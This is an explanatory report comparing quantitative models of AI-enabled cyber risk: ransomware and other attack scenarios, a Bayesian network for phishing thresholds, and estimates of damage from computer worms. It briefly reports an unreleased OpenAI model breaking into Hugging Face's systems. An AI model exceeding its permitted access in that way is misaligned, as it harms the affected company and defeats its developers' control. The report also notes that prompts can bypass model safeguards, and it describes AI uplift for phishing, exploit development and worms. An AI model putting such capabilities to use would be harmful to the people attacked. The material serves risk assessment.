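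The shares don't measure the size of the overall change. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fall in the state-of-the-art setting, so the shares would sum to minus 100% whether the expected loss fell by 5% or 50%. If one factor rises by 20% while another falls by 17%, each gets a share of about half, with opposite signs, although the expected loss hardly changes. A factor with a large share therefore matters only if the scenario's expected loss also changed a lot.

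### Which tactics AI helps most

Murray and colleagues divide the change in the chance of success among tactics in the same way. In their summary, they report that AI provides more uplift in execution, impact and initial access than in the other eleven tactics. Their results section adds lateral movement and privilege escalation to this list. The two lists are compatible, but the researchers do not explain the cutoff for either.

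Both lists leave out a lot of variation between scenarios. In the state-of-the-art setting, initial access is among the most important tactics in many scenarios, but its contribution is negative in some, even where the total loss rises. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts' narrow ranges are again responsible.

The modelling rules also favour these five tactics. A tactic that a scenario leaves out counts as zero, as lateral movement does in invoice fraud. Tactics that start at 85% or more keep their baseline values, so the model can't show any gain from AI. In the small-firm ransomware model, these rules leave exactly five tactics that AI can change, the same five as in the results section, so the modellers had settled the list for that scenario before anyone estimated the effect of AI. The other eight models may differ, but a tactic's absence from the list is not evidence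 that AI is no help with it. This applies especially to the preparatory tactics, which SaferAI often fixes at 100% even though they are close to the costliest stages in Google DeepMind's survey.

In the small-firm ransomware model, execution accounts for about 35% of the increase in the chance of success in the state-of-the-art setting, based on the estimated means. The other four tactics account for 14% to 17% each. In the saturated setting, initial access accounts for the most, 31%, followed by execution and privilege escalation at 23% each. The larger share for initial access fits the jump that the human experts expected in that tactic from the harder BountyBench tasks.

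The human panel's answers to the same questions produce a different order. In the state-of-the-art setting, privilege escalation accounts for most of the increase and lateral movement accounts for little. At saturation, the contributions are more even. Both groups used the same scenario, baseline and benchmarks, so the difference comes mainly from who made the estimates, though their state-of-the-art tasks also differed slightly.

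SaferAI also used the human estimates to see where attackers fail most often. Privilege escalation is a bigger obstacle than lateral movement without AI, but a smaller one with the AI of autumn 2025. Initial access is the second-largest obstacle in both cases but becomes less important in the saturated setting. If these estimates are right, a small company would have reason to invest in separating the parts of its network, because keeping intruders out would become harder. According to the simulated experts, too, no AI, however capable, could overcome a properly divided network.

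### How uncertainty grows with capability

In almost every model, the range of possible losses widens as AI becomes more capable, partly because the losses themselves grow. If AI doubled every possible loss, the range in dollars would also double, but relative uncertainty would stay the same.

For small-firm ransomware, the simulated experts' estimates of the yearly loss become more certain in relative terms. The top of their 90% range is about 200 times the bottom in the state-of-the-art setting and 96 times the bottom in the saturated one. The range widens by more than $1 billion in dollar terms, but its bottom rises proportionally much more than its top.

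Murray and colleagues correct for scale by dividing each distribution by the width of its middle half. The human experts' corrected estimates still have longer tails at higher levels of capability, so the extreme losses lie further from the typical ones. One would expect this from people judging an AI that nobody had yet seen. The simulated experts' estimates show no clear pattern, and their uncertainty is lowest in the state-of-the-art setting. There is therefore good support for the claim that uncertainty grows with capability in one scenario, from a panel of nine people. In the other eight scenarios, the wider ranges may mostly reflect larger losses.

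### Which comparisons the results can support

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrations of what such models can offer, not as forecasts. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, mainly because their use of simulated experts is experimental. They think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first.

Among the relative results, comparisons with the baseline are the least reliable, because SaferAI's modellers chose the baseline ranges while simulated experts chose most of the ranges for attacks with AI. A difference in how the two groups choose ranges can look like an effect of AI. It contributed to the falls in two of the nine scenarios, which probably aren't real, so the count of seven out of nine is less reliable than it appears.

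Comparisons between the state-of-the-art and saturated settings are more reliable, because the same simulated experts estimated both. The finding that more capable AI leads to larger losses does not depend on the baseline, and the human panel agreed with it for small-firm ransomware. These comparisons are also more useful now, because the strongest models of late 2026 are probably closer to the saturated setting than to the state of the art in autumn 2025.

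Rankings of scenarios are harder to trust because they depend on each scenario's baseline and on how much the simulated experts narrowed its ranges, which varied between scenarios. A bank deciding whether to spend more on preventing invoice fraud or ransomware would need to know the dollar losses from both, but Murray and colleagues give them only for ransomware against small firms.

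## A network for setting risk thresholds: the phishing case

SaferAI's models estimate yearly losses but do not set a limit on acceptable loss. Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley, start with a risk threshold. In their January 2026 report, they propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI model has crossed it. For their one example, AI-assisted phishing, they choose the variables and the evidence for each. They do not turn that evidence into probabilities, so nobody can use the network to judge a model yet.

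### Few thresholds contain numbers

Jackson and colleagues compared leading developers' cyber thresholds and found five common weaknesses:

- Developers concentrate on dramatic new abilities, such as breaking into a fully patched company network without human help, and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary attacks.
- A model either crosses the threshold or doesn't, with no probability attached.
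- Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" have no clear definition.
- Many developers compare a new model with existing AI models, not with attackers who have no AI.
- It is often unclear whether the threshold assumes a beginner or an expert is using the model.

The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Suppose a developer acts only when a model raises risk by 10% or more over the previous model. Five models in a row could each raise it by 9%, for a total of 54%, without triggering any action.

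Only a few developers had used numbers, none of which were probabilities. One criterion from Magic, a small AI company, is a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker pays to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind planned a similar cost measure but did not publish it. Meta refers to software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework had a threshold for models that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

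Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, emphasise quantitative benchmarks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows how a yes-or-no threshold works when the answer is uncertain. OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was cautious, but "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, which might justify different safeguards.

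Parts of the Berkeley review are now out of date. By April 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber category. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### From a threshold to a network

An AI model crosses the example threshold if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' behaviour enough that either defenders can no longer keep up or the threat landscape shifts rapidly or dramatically. The test of whether defenders can keep up is how easily they can mitigate attacks and recover from them.

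Jackson and colleagues adapted this wording from their group's earlier paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Raman and colleagues wanted thresholds to include percentages and likelihoods eventually, but set them cautiously low for the time being because reliable estimates did not exist. The 2026 version adds mitigation and recovery as measures of defence, but "rapid or dramatic" is as vague as the words the group criticises. Jackson and colleagues concede that their wording keeps some of the usual faults and say their contribution is the method for making it measurable.

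They divide the threshold into six parts: reconnaissance, social engineering (manipulating people), vulnerability discovery, exploit development, credential theft, and improvements to attackers' code and processes. Social engineering divides further into AI-enabled phishing, deepfakes and other methods. For phishing, the nodes include:

- AI linguistic mastery: how well the model writes.
- Lure credibility: how convincing the message is.
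- Threat-actor profile: who is using the model.
- Defence detection rate: how much phishing the defences catch.
- Defender adaptation speed: how quickly defenders respond to new methods.

In an example diagram, the final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram links this to attackers' abilities and to defences such as email filtering. Another possible node, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, has four states. Their probabilities might depend on how available offensive AI tools are and how well current detection works.

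### Evidence for the nodes

Jackson and colleagues group the evidence under four ways AI could help phishers, and pair each with evidence about defence:

| AI's contribution | Evidence about attackers | Evidence about defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Standard benchmarks; attempts to get round a model's refusals and filters | Tests of filters and of tools that detect AI-generated content |
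| Targeting and personalisation | Standard benchmarks; threat intelligence | Loss of detection accuracy on personalised messages; studies of staff retraining |
| Automated attacks | Tests of multi-step planning and tool use; price and availability of criminal AI services | Time taken to contain an attack; how often defenders update their detection models |
| Greater volume | Past phishing counts; attackers' access to strong models; studies of uplift at different skill levels | How often AI models refuse harmful requests; cost of defences and the chance that companies use them properly |

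Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) have already collected some of this evidence in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent emails to 101 people in four groups. Among those who received arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote without human help, and 56% for AI emails with some human involvement.

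The network needs a node for the type of attacker because these results imply that automation helps experts and beginners differently. An expert who switches to the automated system gets the same click rate for less work, while a beginner who would otherwise send arbitrary emails goes from a 12% click rate to 54%. These rates are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73% for the automated emails and from 4% to 30% for the arbitrary ones.

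More recent evidence suggests that a node for personalisation should also account for accuracy. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working Americans simulated phishing emails written by GPT-4o with four levels of workplace detail, from just the employer's name to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. The odds therefore roughly double from the lowest level to the highest, so if 20% of people said they would click at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, so an AI system that adds more details may do worse if its research is poor.

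The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, and they said what they intended to do instead of clicking a real link. Their answers are therefore better evidence about which details make a phishing email more effective than about how many people would click. Francia and colleagues also found that, among people who did not intend to click, those who saw more personalised emails were less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. If employees do the same at work, security teams will hear about personalised attacks later, so personalisation would affect defender adaptation speed as well as lure credibility.

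The evidence on volume is harder to use. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The node is supposed to represent only the increase caused by AI, but these counts include growth from all causes. Some of that growth came before capable chatbots were widely available.

Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would use expert estimates and give each one a weight equivalent to a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert expects a 40% click rate and the modellers give this the weight of 20 emails. If a later trial records 54 clicks from 100 emails, the combined estimate is:

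(20 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.54) / 120 = 52%

The expert's opinion matters less as data accumulate. SaferAI's network has no such mechanism.

### An illustrative calculation

The following example shows what the network still needs. Its click rates come from Heiding and colleagues, and everything else in it is made up. It also replaces the network's final variable with whether the employee clicks a link, because the study measured clicks.

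| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a generic email that arrives | 12% | Study |
| Clicks on a personalised email that arrives | 54% | Study |
| Generic emails stopped by the filter | 90% | Invented |
| Personalised emails stopped by the filter | 80% | Invented |
| Share of emails personalised, without capable AI | 5% | Invented |
| Share of emails personalised, with capable AI | 60% | Invented |

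The chance that an email leads to a click is:

Without capable AI: 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.54 = 1.7%

With capable AI: 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.54 = 7.0%

AI roughly quadruples the chance of a click, although the invented shares largely determine the size of the increase.

AI can also improve the filter. Jackson and colleagues cite the same phishing study, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter stopped that share of both kinds of email, the chance of a click would fall to 1.0% when attackers have capable AI and 0.4% when they don't. Whether AI has increased the risk then depends on the baseline. The 1.0% is lower than the 1.7% for the old filter and attackers without AI, but more than double the 0.4% for the new filter and attackers without AI. A threshold based on "uplift" therefore has to specify its baseline.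 The 97.25% may be too optimistic, because attackers can test their messages against a filter and rewrite them until they get through.

A real network would need many more numbers. If the four-state volume node depended on two other nodes with three states each, that node alone would need nine probability distributions, or 27 separate values. Jackson and colleagues built some small trial networks and concluded that enough information exists, but they expect extracting and combining it to be the most laborious part of the project.

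### Running a new model through the network

When a developer tests a new AI model, the result changes the probabilities of the relevant node, and the network recalculates everything that depends on it. Suppose the node for AI linguistic mastery has two states, capable and not capable, and the developer thinks they are equally likely before testing. A capable model passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one that is not capable passes 20% of the time. If the new model passes, Bayes' rule gives:

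P(capable | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

With the original filter, the estimated chance of a click rises from 4.3% to 6.0% if the model passes the test. If the model fails, the probability that it is capable falls to 11% and the chance of a click falls to 2.3%.

The developer also needs a limit to decide whether to add safeguards. Suppose it adds them if there is more than a 10% chance that the model would at least double the click rate, which any capable model does in this example. A model that passes the test is far above the limit, and even one that fails is slightly above it, at 11%. A second failure would reduce the probability to 1.5% if the two tests were independent. But tests often share flaws, such as a poor prompt, so a second failure would probably reduce it by less.

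Jackson and colleagues deliberately do not specify the limit. They argue that how much risk people should have to tolerate is a social question, not a statistical one, because most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks did not choose the risk. GovAI also considers it unclear whether the threshold for action should be a 10% rise in cybercrime due to AI or some other amount. Raman and colleagues argue against leaving the choice to industry and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

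The limit also depends on how much of the risk the network covers. Phishing is only one branch of one of the six parts of the example threshold. If each part had an independent 5% chance of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 26%. A limit for a phishing network alone would therefore have to be much stricter than a limit for all cyber risk.

Another problem is that the network's final variable is an employee opening an email, whereas the threshold is defenders losing the ability to keep up. To estimate the probability of crossing the threshold as worded, the modellers would have to add what happens afterwards, including how quickly companies contain and recover from break-ins.

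### Limits and alternatives

Jackson and colleagues consider three other methods. They reject labels such as high, medium and low risk because people interpret them differently and because such labels can't show small changes in AI capability. Fault trees are useful for tracing a failure back to its possible root causes, but their fixed structure is poorly suited to changing AI systems. Monte Carlo simulation, they say, usually requires good historical data to set the input distributions.

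The last objection is weak because SaferAI combines the two methods using expert estimates, and a Bayesian network with no data would need the same experts. The stronger argument for Bayesian networks is that they can update many linked estimates when new evidence arrives. Researchers have used them in other fields with little data, for example to study ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants.

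Bayesian networks have several limitations. Nodes with only two states, such as success and failure, leave out partial success. The network becomes obsolete unless someone keeps supplying evidence and reviewing both its structure and its numbers. Industry reports are an important source for the baselines, but they may exaggerate phishing to sell products. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers changing their messages in response to filters and defenders then changing the filters. Modellers would need a separate copy of the variables for each period to represent this.

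Checking the network would be difficult because no dataset records when a cyber risk became intolerable. Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks, such as comparing the network's structure with known attack chains and its output with the results of simulated attacks. Another is to enter only what people knew before a real AI-enabled campaign and see whether the network predicts it. A handful of campaigns would be a weak test, though, because a 30% estimate could be right even if the attack then happened.

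### How it compares with SaferAI's models

| | Berkeley network | SaferAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether an AI model crosses a threshold | Estimate losses with and without AI |
| Coverage | Phishing, as an example | Nine attack scenarios |
| Final variable | Whether an employee opens a malicious email | Expected annual loss in dollars |
| Evidence about AI | Benchmarks, simulated attacks, human studies and threat intelligence | Two hacking benchmarks |
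| Defences | Separate nodes | Part of the estimates for each tactic |
| Probabilities | Not yet estimated from the evidence | Estimated by modellers, experts and simulated experts |

Because each defence has its own node, modellers can change one defence and see the effect, as with the better filter above. In SaferAI's models, they would have to revise every tactic that the filter affects. Separate nodes also make disagreements easier to locate, an advantage that SaferAI's team claims for its own networks in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Two people who disagree about whether a model is too dangerous might find that they agree about how well it writes and disagree only about the filter.

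The Berkeley design would also measure persuasion directly, which SaferAI's two benchmarks do not. Results from phishing studies could improve SaferAI's estimate for invoice fraud, but the modellers would have to apply them to the right parameter. In SaferAI's access-broker model, for instance, an attempt begins when an employee clicks, so a higher click rate would increase the number of attempts and leave the probability of success unchanged.

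## Estimating the damage from AI-enabled computer worms

A single release of a computer worm can damage hundreds of thousands of computers, but such attacks are rare. Halstead and Righetti count only two worms since 2009 that damaged data on a large scale and cost at least $1 billion. Their GovAI report estimates the probability of another such attack in a given year, its cost, and how the probability and the yearly loss would change if AI could do the hardest part of the work.

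### Why only one scenario

Halstead and Righetti consider only the economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They leave out worms that spy, damage physical equipment or recruit computers for denial-of-service attacks, as well as worms that rewrite themselves after release.

They chose this scenario because worms may have caused the costliest cyberattacks ever, and because many people would release one if they could. They also think most of those people can't because they lack a single skill. Espionage and attacks on power grids require a much wider mix of skills, so progress in any one skill would matter less.

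The model is deliberately simple. It gives each class of attacker a probability of being willing to attack and a probability of being able to, and it uses the same damage figure for all classes. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that simple models forecast about as well as complex ones when data are scarce. A simple model also makes it easier to see which assumption most affects the result.

### Who would release a worm

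The main historical source is researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. Thirteen of them appeared by 2004, and many of these were apparently the work of low-skilled individuals. One of these, ILOVEYOU, reached about 50 million systems in 2000, and its creator seems to have wanted to prove his skill. Microsoft then introduced email filtering and regular security updates, and major worms nearly stopped appearing. Halstead and Righetti conclude that lone hackers still wanted to launch major worms but no longer could.

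Criminal groups have more to lose from releasing a worm, because it attracts police attention and leaves them with thousands of victims to negotiate with. A Ukrainian gang's Conficker worm infected about 10 million machines in 2008 and became so notorious that the gang never used it for a major attack. States risk hitting themselves or their allies, as Russia did when NotPetya spread to Russian companies. North Korea worries less about retaliation, but the payment addresses for its WannaCry worm received only about $250,000, compared with the $81 million it took in a targeted theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

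This evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement about organised groups. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one experienced criminal or terrorist group would be willing in a given year at 4%. The median expert in their survey said 60%, and the median superforecaster said 90%.

### The decisive capability

They consider the ability to develop an "elite exploit" decisive. An elite exploit is attack code that works without any action by the victim, runs remotely with at least an administrator's rights, and affects software on more than 10 million systems. Developing one includes finding the software flaw it uses.

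Halstead and Righetti's best evidence comes from 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). North Korea released the WannaCry worm four weeks later, and Russia released NotPetya within eleven weeks of the leak. Both worms used the leaked code. The NSA had reportedly spent nearly a year on the main exploit, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost $100,000 to $1 million. Exploit brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for comparable ones, which suggests that few people can make them.

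But the leak also suggests that access to exploits is not the only bottleneck. Anyone could download them, yet only states turned them into highly damaging worms before most users had installed the fix, and even one of those worms, WannaCry, was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti therefore estimate that a professional hacker working alone and given an elite exploit would have only an 8% chance of completing the rest of the work within a year.

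An elite exploit may not be necessary either. Reviewers of the report suggested that a worm could combine several weaker exploits, rely on users to click something, or adapt to defences as it spreads. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers announced a prototype AI worm that could target any known flaw and had spread across a test network without human help, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). The test provides no evidence about economic damage, but if such worms work outside the laboratory, a developer who tests only for elite exploits could miss a dangerous model.

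### What the 2017 worms cost

Damage estimates for older worms vary too widely to be of much use. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti therefore rely on estimates for the two worms of 2017.

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found one academic study with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Eight large companies reported $1.8 billion in direct costs. The study compared these companies' customers with similar businesses that had no link to a victim, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The total of $9.1 billion, in 2017 dollars, may be too high because some of the lost sales went to competitors or were only delayed, or too low because it excludes governments and all Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine.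 A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion, or about $17,000 per infected computer.

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers. If each infection had cost as much as one from NotPetya, the total would be about $4 billion. This figure serves as an upper limit because WannaCry did less harm to each machine. Scaling up from losses at English hospitals gives an estimate of about $1 billion.

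### How bad the next one could be

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained a kill switch that a researcher triggered after about seven hours, and Russia designed NotPetya to stay mostly within Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost of worst-case versions in several ways:

| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' response and the shrinking supply of new targets |
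| Apply Ukraine's reported loss of 0.5% of GDP to the whole world | $408 billion | Depends on one official's unverified figure |
| Replace 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Use scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Assumes the worm arrives by email; some calculations are unpublished |

The third figure appears to be a slip, since 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

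The highest estimates come from assuming that damage grows in proportion to infections. Halstead and Righetti doubt this, because a company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less damage. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the worm encrypts roughly 30 million to 73 million computers and causes less than $3,000 in damage per computer, compared with $17,000 for NotPetya.

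They conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have cost around $100 billion, and they suggest a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today. They do not use this range consistently, since the risk model has a lower bound of $1 billion and one calculation from the survey has an upper bound of $100 billion.

### Reworking the yearly estimate

The table shows Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. "Willing" is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch a worm that year if able. The last column is the product of the three before it.

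| Attacker | Willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist (OC1) | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Lone professional (OC2) | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| Experienced group (OC3) | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| Capable state (OC4) | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Leading state (OC5) | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

To combine the classes, the model multiplies the chances that each one does not attack and subtracts the result from 1:

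1 − (1 × 0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.9868 × 0.9715) = 4.2%

If a worm causes $40 billion in damage, roughly the middle of the $10–150 billion range on a logarithmic scale, the expected loss is $1.7 billion a year. The expected annual loss is about $420 million if the damage is $10 billion, and $6.3 billion if it is $150 billion. Almost all of this risk comes from states.

If AI raised a lone professional's chance of developing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, the chance of an attack by that class would become 0.85 × 0.25 × 0.08, or 1.7%. The total chance of an attack would rise to 5.8% and the expected loss to $2.3 billion, an increase of about $650 million.

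Halstead and Righetti report a larger increase, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Their AI scenario allows for changes in every class's abilities, and they note that an AI system good at exploits would probably also be good at the other programming. If AI also raised the lone professional's chance of completing the rest from 8% to 50%, the total would reach 14.4% and the added loss would be about $4.1 billion.

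The formula has a more serious problem with large classes of attackers. Survey respondents put the number of lone professionals at 10,000 to 100,000. Suppose each has a 2% chance of being able to build a worm, independently of the others. The chance of an attack is then 2% if one of them is willing and 87% if 100 are. The formula gives about 2% in both cases, because it accounts only for whether anyone is willing and treats everyone in a class as equally capable. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better. Without one, the model could greatly underestimate the risk from lone hackers, whom AI is expected to help most.

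The baseline also multiplies the chance of developing an exploit by the chance of using it, so it omits attackers who obtain an exploit from a leak, which is how both worms of 2017 came about.

### Checking the model against direct answers

As a check, GovAI also asked its survey respondents about the overall risk, which SaferAI has not yet done. Both rounds of the survey had 13 superforecasters, but the number of experts fell from eight in mid-2025 to four that winter.

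| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, baseline | about 12% | 5% |
| The same, with AI that can develop elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with AI that can develop elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups expected AI to multiply the risk by about three to five. They agreed less about the size of the risk, and Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausible. There were two major worms between 2009 and 2025, which implies a probability of about 13% a year and an expected loss of around $1 billion, a tenth or less of what respondents estimated.

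Very unlikely disasters may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Multiplying that chance by the midpoint of the range gives $5.5 billion a year, more than half of the group's $10 billion total. Damage in that range is far above the paper's upper limit.

The detailed answers do not match the direct ones either. With the experts' median estimates of willingness and ability, the formula gives a 38% chance of a major worm each year without further AI progress, compared with 26% using the superforecasters' estimates. These figures differ from the direct answers partly because the formula also covers worms that cause less than $10 billion in damage. But if the yearly chance had been 38% since 2017, there would have been only a 2% chance of eight years without such a worm. The experts' estimates came from the four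 who took part in the second round, so one unusual answer could have changed the result considerably.

### What evaluators would measure

Halstead and Righetti tie their AI scenario to a study result in which access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to find a flaw and develop an elite exploit for it. They recommend that AI companies test for this capability and consider safeguards if they find it.

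Such an uplift study would measure the danger more directly than a puzzle score, but with 20 hackers it would take five years of working time. If five of them succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Each success would also leave the testers with a dangerous exploit to keep secret.

In practice, developers test the AI system itself. Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos also developed an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that met every part of the elite definition except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD. Anthropic's specialists obtained these results with large computing budgets, so they do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do.

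When Halstead and Righetti wrote their report, they thought no publicly available model met their standard, but they could not rule out that Mythos would meet it if anyone could download it without safeguards. The median expert had expected AI to meet the standard in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives two dates for each group). Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative. They cite an estimate that open models trail the frontier by about six months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by that estimate a comparable open model would appear in about October.

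### What limits the damage

Ordinary security improvements have made it harder for worms to spread. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected. Modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of others, even if the worm uses an unknown flaw. These are the main reasons Halstead and Righetti treat the worst cases of 2017 as close to the upper limit today.

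Software updates help only once users install them. Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of users of common software now install updates within two weeks to three months. AI can help attackers write exploits and help defenders write fixes, but it does less to speed up installation. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a new AI capability to raise the risk for up to about three months. After six to twelve months, defenders may start to gain as companies release new software that AI has already checked for flaws.

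The estimated increase of $1 billion to $10 billion assumes that AI does not help defenders and that anyone can download the model without safeguards. The estimate would probably be too high for a model with effective controls.

### Rare worms and everyday crime

SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small companies contains 128 successful attacks a year. If AI doubled that number, good incident records could show the change within a year or two. A worm with a 4.2% yearly probability would appear about once in 24 years, and distinguishing 4.2% from the 5.8% in the example above would take centuries of records. New data would come too slowly to correct the GovAI model, so its estimates depend much more than SaferAI's on a few historical cases and on judgement.

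The SaferAI design suits decisions about recurring losses, such as which attack steps a company should defend first, but not decisions about how a government should prepare for a worm.

An AI developer can use the GovAI design to identify a particular skill worth testing before release, and to estimate that the expected damage is probably in the billions of dollars a year rather than the millions. But the design has only one AI scenario, in which a model helps 25% of hackers, so it gives no estimate for a model that helps 5%. It also doesn't cover what happens after the first major worm, because that attack could either prompt better security or inspire imitators.

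Halstead and Righetti also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable. A worm that caused $40 billion in damage would far exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's law but fall short of the $100 billion that OpenAI uses to define severe harm.

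## Defenders, safeguards and extreme losses

Multiplying SaferAI's most likely values gives a yearly loss from ransomware attacks on small companies of $102 million if the gangs have no AI, and $564 million if they have an AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks. Both figures assume that companies' defences stay the same and that no attack causes an enormous loss. The $564 million figure also assumes that every gang can use the AI without restriction. Changing any one of these assumptions can move the result by $100 million or more.

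### Defences that never improve

Murray and colleagues leave AI-assisted defence out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They cite two works in support, one of which is about biology. They also say later versions could easily include defence.

Software makers, at least, adopted AI promptly in 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes a speech that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) prepared for 3 November. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC head credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of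 flaws.

But a fix protects people only once they have installed it, and AI can help attackers exploit the flaw before then. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before the update containing them reaches users. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even someone who installed every update on the first day would have been exposed. These exploits require the victim to click something, so they are less useful to the ransomware gang in SaferAI's model, which breaks in through internet-facing systems.

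Organisations that run software also face a heavier workload. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told them to prepare for a wave of fixes for flaws neglected over decades. According to the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, defenders can do a lot with AI but can't use it the way attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's systems, while a defender whose agent crashes them halts its own operations. So the claim that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders looks doubtful for companies that write software and more plausible for those that only use it.

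Faster patching might also not lower SaferAI's ransomware estimate. In that model, an attempt begins only after the gang has found a company with an unpatched flaw, so patching reduces the number of possible victims but not the chance that an attempt succeeds. Murray and colleagues cite British agencies' estimate that 10% of devices may still lack a fix four months after its release. If a million suitable companies used the same product, 100,000 would be vulnerable at that rate. If AI helped reduce the unpatched share to 1%, 10,000 would remain. With the most capable AI, all the gangs in the model together make 4,500 attempts a year, so they would still have enough targets and the estimated loss would stay the same.

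Better detection could do more, because it can stop a gang at any later tactic. If it made each of the eight tactics after initial access 10% less likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would fall by 57% and the yearly loss would drop from $564 million to $243 million. In *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Yong (2026) expects AI to speed up both detection and response. Small companies may not benefit this much, since many have few staff to act on an alert.

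If attackers adopt AI first but defenders catch up, the extra losses are partly temporary. If defenders achieve that improvement in detection after six months, the loss would be about $400 million that year and $243 million in each later year, unless attackers improved again. A model with fixed defences gives $564 million for every year.

Leaving out defenders can also make the cost of AI look too low. If 20,000 companies kept ransomware losses at $102 million by each spending an extra $10,000 a year on security, AI would cost them $200 million a year. The expected loss would not change, because it includes only damage from attacks.

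### Multiplying by the chance of access

Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions of their risk models multiply by an access factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI. They left it out because people could still bypass the safeguards of even the most advanced AI models with prompts.

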